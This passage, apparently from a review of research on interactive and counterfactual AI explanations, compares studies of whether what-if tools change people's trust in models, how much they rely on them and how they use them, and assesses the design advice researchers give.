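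After practice, everyone rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the model. They then saw 20 new mushrooms without any explanation or prediction, and could either answer themselves or hand the decision to the model. A correct answer earned 15 points, while a wrong one lost 10 points in the low-risk group and 25 in the high-risk group.

Editing did not significantly affect satisfaction, trust ratings after practice, or how often people delegated. The level of risk did not significantly affect delegation either. Judging from the published analysis, delegation rates with the two versions differed by about 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

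People relied on the model too little. They delegated only 35 per cent of decisions and were wrong in 44.8 per cent of those they made themselves, while the model was wrong about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, delegating in the low-risk group would earn an average of about 10 points per mushroom, compared with about 4 for answering alone. In the high-risk group, delegating would earn about 7 points, while answering alone would lose about 3. An explanation that led people to delegate more would therefore have raised their scores, even if they learned nothing about mushrooms from it.

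By the end, more people said they leaned towards trusting the model. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues attribute this to the model's low error rate. That is plausible, because a typical participant delegated seven mushrooms to the model and saw it get five or six right, but got about six of the other 13 wrong themselves. However, the experiment had no group that used a worse model, so it can't confirm the explanation.

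People who delegated more gave slightly higher trust ratings afterwards, but delegation explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in those ratings. The researchers conclude that perceived and demonstrated trust are separate. The weak relationship supports this, although the rating scale may have added noise. Its middle option was "I feel ignorant about the model", which is different from moderate trust.

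### A loan game with 15 players

The smallest study produced the result most favourable to interaction. Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, built a loan-approval game with a good model (about 90 per cent accurate) and a bad one (about 65 per cent). Players used both models with one of four kinds of explanation, then rated their trust.

| Explanation | Average trust (1–5) |
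|---|---|
| None | 2.98 |
| Basic (feature importance) | 3.51 |
| Contextual (more detailed) | 3.87 |
| Interactive (users could ask questions) | 4.22 |

The averages rise in the expected order, but only 15 people took part, so each group had about four people. Contextual and interactive explanations differed by 0.35 points, with a margin of error of about one point. Sunny reports a significant difference among the groups, but an ordinary test on 15 people using the published averages and standard deviations gives a *p*-value of about 0.1. The result would be significant if each player's ratings of the two models were treated as independent, but those ratings aren't independent.

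The paper also claims that 15 people were enough to detect a medium-sized effect at the 1 per cent level. Detecting an effect of that size with four groups would take roughly 250 people. The paper also gives the number of loans as five in one place and 15 per model in another, and the top score on the trust scale as both five and seven.

The paper doesn't report average trust separately for the good and bad models under each kind of explanation. Those figures would be the most useful, because Sunny writes that people were more accepting of the bad model when they could interpret its reasoning or challenge it. The paper presents this as a sign that people value a transparent process. But if interaction makes people more tolerant of a model that is wrong a third of the time, it could also make them rely on it when they shouldn't.

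### Fairness and the chance to ask questions

In a much larger survey, *From Explaining to Engaging*, Aljuneidi, Heuten and colleagues (2025) described an AI decision in a child-welfare case to 562 people. Some read a static explanation, some could reorder the factors behind the decision, and some could ask questions about it. Interaction had no significant effect on how fair people thought the AI system was, or on their willingness to see it adopted. The content of the explanation and people's existing attitudes to AI mattered more.

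Someone may trust a model's accuracy and still think it unfair for a machine to decide about a child, much as some participants in the admissions experiment thought it unfair for one to decide about applicants. People who read about an imaginary case may also care less about asking questions than parents whose own child is involved.

### Trust in a weak model and a strong one

Two older experiments come closer to showing whether explanations help people trust a good model more than a bad one. In *No Explainability without Accountability*, Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues (2020) asked people to review a simple classifier that sorted emails into hockey and baseball. The classifier was 76.5 per cent accurate in one experiment and 94.4 per cent in the other. Each experiment had 180 participants, half of whom saw the three words that most influenced each prediction.

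Average trust was 4.1 out of 7 for the weak classifier and 5.1 for the strong one. Highlighting the words a classifier relied on significantly lowered trust in the weak classifier but had no significant overall effect on trust in the strong one. The weak classifier often relied on words that seemed irrelevant, and people who saw these words highlighted were far more likely to say it wasn't good enough, even though everyone in that experiment saw the same 20 predictions. A useful explanation should lower trust when a model has poor reasons for its answers. The researchers ran the two experiments separately and did not test whether the effect of explanations differed between them.

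Some participants could also give feedback by correcting a label or suggesting three important words. This was a form of interactive machine learning rather than a what-if query, because people expected the classifier to learn from their feedback. The classifier didn't change during the experiment, but the researchers had told participants that it would use the feedback afterwards.

Feedback significantly raised trust in the weak classifier. The added trust may have been reasonable, because when Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied the feedback, corrected labels raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points and suggested words raised it by 9.7. For the strong classifier, the gains were at most 1.4 points. People who had to suggest words for the strong classifier without seeing an explanation trusted it less than people who neither gave feedback nor saw an explanation.

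Of the people who gave the weak classifier no feedback, 47 per cent still expected it to do better on new emails. People using a what-if tool could easily make a similar mistake. A loan officer who spends ten minutes changing an application and seeing the model's mistakes may think she is teaching it, and trust it more the next day for no good reason.

The experiment with the weak email classifier also shows that ratings of accuracy can be a poor substitute for ratings of trust. People who suggested words trusted the classifier more than people who gave no feedback, but rated its accuracy lower. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses people's estimates of a system's accuracy as an indirect measure of trust. In the email experiment, researchers using this measure could have concluded that feedback lowered trust, even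 though people's direct ratings of trust were higher with feedback.

### Ratings and choices compared

| Study | What it compared | Trust ratings | Choosing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues | Ranges with no explanation | Not measured | More often, unless features were hidden |
| Le and colleagues | Counterfactuals about confidence with no explanation | Higher | Not measured |
| Abbaspour Onari and colleagues | Editable chart with fixed chart | No significant difference | No significant difference |
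| Sunny | Interactive explanation with none | Higher, but with 15 people | Not reported |
| Aljuneidi and colleagues | Interactive explanation with static one | No significant difference in fairness or willingness to adopt | Not measured |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, weak model | Highlighted words with none | Lower | Not measured |
| Smith-Renner and colleagues, strong model | Highlighted words with none | No significant overall difference | Not measured |

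The studies in which counterfactuals raised trust ratings did not report people's choices. Counterfactuals also raised reliance in the house-price study, but it did not collect ratings, so it's unclear whether one explanation would raise both trust ratings and reliance. The evidence is better for static counterfactuals than for interactive ones, since both larger studies of interaction found no significant effect on people's attitudes.

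Ratings and choices differed most clearly in the mushroom experiment. By the end, many people leaned towards trusting the model, although they had made almost two thirds of the decisions without it. They may have learned too late that the model was better than they were, or preferred to make their own mistakes. A loan officer could have another reason to decide alone if her employer would hold her responsible for the model's errors.

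## How people use these tools

To learn what people do with the controls, researchers watch them work, ask them to think aloud, interview them or log their clicks. These methods can show which strategies people use, what confuses them and what they ignore, which an experiment's average scores can't. Because the studies are small and few have a comparison group, they usually can't show whether a tool made anyone's decisions more accurate.

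### Fifteen people thinking aloud

Before their main experiment, Liu and colleagues watched 15 people over Zoom make predictions and talk through their reasons. The participants came from university mailing lists, and only some had a background in machine learning. Each did the ICPSR bail task and the biography task, with static explanations for one and interactive explanations for the other.

In Liu and colleagues' study, some participants used the what-if controls only when the researchers prompted them, while others tried so many edits that their sessions ran long. Liu and colleagues don't report how many participants did each. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do", and asked for examples. Kölmel and colleagues expect beginners to have this problem.

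Another participant used the controls for only the first few cases, to see where the AI's answer changed, and then felt no need for them when making predictions. If many people work like this, use may fall during a session because they have learned what they wanted to know. This could partly explain why fewer people moved the sliders on the later claims in the fact-checking experiment, but click logs aren't enough to tell how many of those who stopped had finished learning and how many had given up.

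The sessions also showed why people overruled the model. One participant rejected a prediction because drug offences seemed minor. Another compared a defendant with earlier ones who had also committed drug offences but, unlike this defendant, had previously failed to appear in court. The participant therefore predicted no violation, apparently from those two features alone. Someone can learn a real pattern from a model and still misuse it by ignoring other features. Liu and colleagues don't say which kind of explanation these two participants had, so the mistakes may have nothing to do with interaction.

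After the pilot, the researchers added an animated video, which met the request for examples, and a counter that reminded people how many cases they had used the controls on. The counter makes sense for people who had overlooked the controls, but less sense for those who had already learned enough from them. Every group with interactive explanations in the main experiment got both additions, so the results can't show whether either one changed how people used the tool.

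### Judges who mistook hypotheticals for facts

In *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, Yacoby, Green and colleagues (2022) ran think-aloud sessions with eight sitting US judges with 3 to 26.5 years of experience. All worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a points score based on nine facts about a defendant. The counterfactuals were static, but the judges' reactions are also relevant to what-if tools.

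The judges read about invented defendants, saw the recommended release conditions and made a decision. They could then revise their decision after seeing a list of single changes, such as one more missed court date, that would have made the recommendation stricter or more lenient.

At first the judges almost always mistook the hypothetical changes for new facts about the defendant. Several were confused because some changes led to stricter conditions and others to more lenient ones, and wanted to know which set was true. Once the researchers explained that the changes were hypothetical, the judges ignored them, and one judge's reply became the paper's title.

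For the last four judges, the researchers added a live presentation on what the counterfactuals meant and how to use them. Nearly all of these judges could then explain a counterfactual correctly, but they saw no reason to use the information and still set it aside when deciding.

Yacoby and colleagues think the judges responded this way because of their legal training. Judges often ask whether a victim would have been hurt if the defendant had acted differently, but not what would have happened if the defendant had a different record. The procedure may also have contributed to the judges' initial mistake of treating the hypothetical as fact, since asking people whether they want to revise a decision suggests that something has changed. A judge who moved a slider herself would be less likely to make that mistake, but she could still object that an imaginary defendant has no bearing on the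 real one.

One judge suggested two uses for the counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would wonder about the "underlying math". The judge might also use the list to decide what to ask about in court, for example whether a defendant who missed a hearing years ago had since had treatment and settled down. In the second use, as in the earlier example of the loan officer with a letter about the bank's own error, the counterfactual identifies a fact that affects the model's output, and the decision-maker learns something about that fact that is missing from the model's data.

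### Novices and experienced users with a chatbot

Patients have more reason than judges to care about a hypothetical change, because they may be able to make it. *Show Me How* (Bhattacharya, Vanherwegen and Verbert, 2025) describes a tool that explains a neural network's estimate of a patient's risk of heart disease. An algorithm generated counterfactuals using only things a patient can change, and a chatbot based on GPT-4 Turbo, a language model from 2023, turned them into advice. Users could ask the chatbot what-if questions or edit the patient's data in a set of charts. The chatbot could run the neural network to get a new prediction instead of guessing.

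The 34 participants had no technical knowledge of AI. Fourteen had little or no experience of chatbots, and 20 had used them before. All of them played the part of a patient and completed three tasks. Twenty-eight correctly identified the main reasons for a risk score, 32 found a way to lower it, and 30 worked out the effect of a particular change. Everyone had the chatbot, so these figures don't measure how much it helped.

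Experienced users scored about 19 per cent higher on the tasks, a significant difference. They also rated their understanding about 11 per cent higher, and novices reported about 3 per cent more trust, but neither difference was significant.

Based on the logs, experienced users and novices seem to have worked differently. Thirteen of 20 experienced users (65 per cent) used the charts to check the chatbot's advice, compared with 4 of 14 novices (29 per cent), though this gap could be due to chance (exact test, *p* ≈ 0.08). Experienced users also asked more follow-up questions. One asked about the function of a ballpoint pen to see whether the chatbot would answer something unrelated. Novices often just thanked the chatbot or agreed with it.

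Bhattacharya and colleagues see a risk of overreliance in the novices' behaviour but acknowledge that they didn't measure it. They found no made-up or harmful answers in the conversations, so novices who accepted the advice without checking may not have been harmed. To measure overreliance, the researchers would have to include some bad advice and record who followed it. They also couldn't randomly assign people to be novices, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as age or education.

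### Sixty-four versions of a bird

Editing can overwhelm people even with few controls. In *Interactivity x Explainability*, Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues showed 24 people mock-ups of explanations for a bird classifier. In the editable version, people could change six parts of the bird, such as the colour of a wing, and see the prediction and explanation update. Each part had two options, so there were 64 possible birds.

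Twelve people found this overwhelming, and 11 had trouble working out which edit had caused which effect. Most dealt with this by changing one part, looking at the result, and changing it back before trying the next. They did this in 61 of 72 trials. Someone who works this way sees at most six of the 63 altered birds and would miss any effect that depends on two changes together, as in the earlier example of a bank that refuses anyone with a missed payment or high debt.

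Panigrahi and colleagues recommend limiting users to one edit at a time so that they can see what caused each change in the output. This would make individual results clearer, but it would also prevent users from finding effects that appear only when two edits are combined, which they often miss already. A tool could instead start with single edits and then suggest pairs of edits that have an effect only in combination.

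Editing helped clear up specific confusions. Many people didn't understand a static chart that listed the bird's features and crossed some out, and six of them worked out what it meant by changing a feature and watching the bars move. In interviews, 20 of the 24 participants said editing helped them understand the model's reasoning in general. Yet in the survey, people's ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the static and interactive versions. People preferred a simpler interaction, in which labels appeared as they moved the mouse over the image, to both editing and the static display.

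Participants had only about two minutes with each explanation, and some wanted longer. With more time, they might have found the edits less overwhelming.

### Tools for people who build models

Specialists use what-if queries mainly to inspect models. *Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) presented a prototype that let data scientists compare cases and see how each feature affected a prediction. According to Panigrahi and colleagues, its users often used counterfactuals, both as a task in itself and to check how sensitive the model was to a feature. Gamut worked only with generalised additive models, which in their basic form add up a separate contribution from each feature. Changing one feature at a time is much more informative about such a model than about one whose features interact.

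Google's What-If Tool works with any model the user can run. *The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes how a user can edit a case, find the most similar case with a different prediction, or compare two models on the same data. In the paper's example, two models give different predictions about whether a person has a high income, and the user investigates how investment gains affect each model's prediction.

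The researchers first hoped that journalists, activists and civil society groups would use the tool. But users needed a trained model and a dataset, so the researchers limited their audience to people with some machine learning experience. A refused loan applicant would face the same obstacle, since she can't query the bank's model unless the bank gives her access.

Four teams and eight individuals at Google tested an early version of Wexler and colleagues' tool on their own models. They thought aloud while exploring it, then used it in their daily work for two to three weeks before an interview. Wexler and colleagues report that users discovered surprising things about systems they had often already studied with other tools. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether another tool would have revealed the same things as quickly, but a specialist can confirm any fault users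 found by running more tests. In the bail experiment, crowdworkers had no time limit but typically spent only about half a minute on each case.

Specialists' success with what-if tools is weak evidence that what-if queries will help loan officers, because finding faults in a model is a different job from deciding a case with its help. A specialist may find nothing in a hundred queries and still benefit from the next, because correcting a single fault may improve thousands of later predictions. She often also has test data with known outcomes, and the What-If Tool can colour these cases by whether the model got them right, so she can start with the errors and look for their cause. A loan officer can't start from the model's errors because she doesn't know whether the applicant will repay.

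The 2024 interface for exploring language models through counterfactuals is also a tool for understanding a model. Kölmel and colleagues mention that it received good ratings, but these don't show whether its users discovered anything true about the model. Kölmel and colleagues describe similar evidence for a 2020 tool that let non-experts explore a neural network's loan decisions. A panel of scholars judged that the tool could reduce cognitive biases, but their opinion can't show how non-experts would use it.

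The What-If Tool remains available, with little sign of active development. In April 2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed 91 open issues and a last code change in September 2024. By December 2025, PAIR, the Google research group that makes the tool, had archived Facets, the visualisation software that parts of it are built on. PAIR had not archived the What-If Tool or the Learning Interpretability Tool, another program for analysing models interactively, but they may still be unmaintained. Microsoft describes Gamut as a prototype, and its models came from two open-source libraries, InterpretML and PyGAM.

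### What the reviews found

*On Selective, Mutable and Dialogic XAI*, Bertrand and colleagues' 2023 review of 48 studies, concludes that interactive explanations improve perceived usefulness and the joint performance of people and AI, but take longer. Results on mental effort and overconfidence conflicted. The reviewers also found little research on whether interaction makes people more curious or helps them learn.

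The review's findings on usefulness and time match those of the bail experiment, but its finding on performance does not. This may be partly because the review covers many techniques besides what-if queries, including dialogue and ways of choosing what to display. Some earlier studies also had no control group, according to Kölmel and colleagues, and many others lacked information parity. Several experiments that found no gain, including those on birds, loans and word puzzles, came out after the review.

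Later reviews are less positive about the effects. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports mixed findings on understanding, citing both the gains in Cheng and colleagues' admissions experiment and the disappointing results of the bail experiment. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025) reviews the design and evaluation of explanation interfaces. According to Kölmel and colleagues, it found that counterfactuals were the second most common explanation method in these interfaces. They add that researchers have not evaluated most of the interfaces in controlled user studies, so the popularity of counterfactuals is no evidence that they work.

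### Which design advice has been tested?

Researchers give plenty of advice on how to make these tools easier to use, but they have tested little of it directly.

| Advice | Who gives it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest queries to try | Kölmel and colleagues | Only 4 of 34 people used the suggested questions in *Show Me How* |
| Remind people to use the controls | Liu and colleagues | No comparison with a version without reminders |
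| Start with a clear default view | Panigrahi and colleagues | Indirect: students with fixed settings learned as much, with less effort |
| Allow one edit at a time | Panigrahi and colleagues | Not tested, though most people worked this way unprompted |
| Reveal detail gradually | *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* | Some support from the studies it reviews |
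| Match the user's way of reasoning | Yacoby and colleagues | Not tested; coaching alone did not change how four judges decided |
| Leave out changes a person can't make | Bhattacharya and colleagues | No comparison with unrestricted suggestions |

In an early study by Bhattacharya and colleagues, four people had trouble starting a conversation with the chatbot and asked for suggested questions. The researchers added some, but only four of the 34 participants in the main study used them. The researchers think participants already knew what to ask from their tasks. A patient using the chatbot at home would have no such tasks, so she might find the suggestions more useful. Researchers could test this by letting people explore freely and showing suggestions to a random half of them.

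The evidence for good defaults is also indirect. In Kölmel and colleagues' experiment, students with fixed settings couldn't change them, whereas Panigrahi and colleagues want people to start with a clear display and then choose whether to interact. A few controls may be enough. Kölmel and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and others, who found that people wanted some control over an algorithm but not necessarily more of it. That finding is about what people prefer, so it doesn't show how many controls would help them understand a model.

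The best choice also depends on the user's purpose. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that an algorithm might advise an overweight young patient to exercise less to lower a predicted risk of diabetes, and they recommend rules that remove such suggestions. These rules protect the patient from bad advice, but a specialist checking the model needs to see the suggestion because it may be the clearest sign that the model has learned something false.
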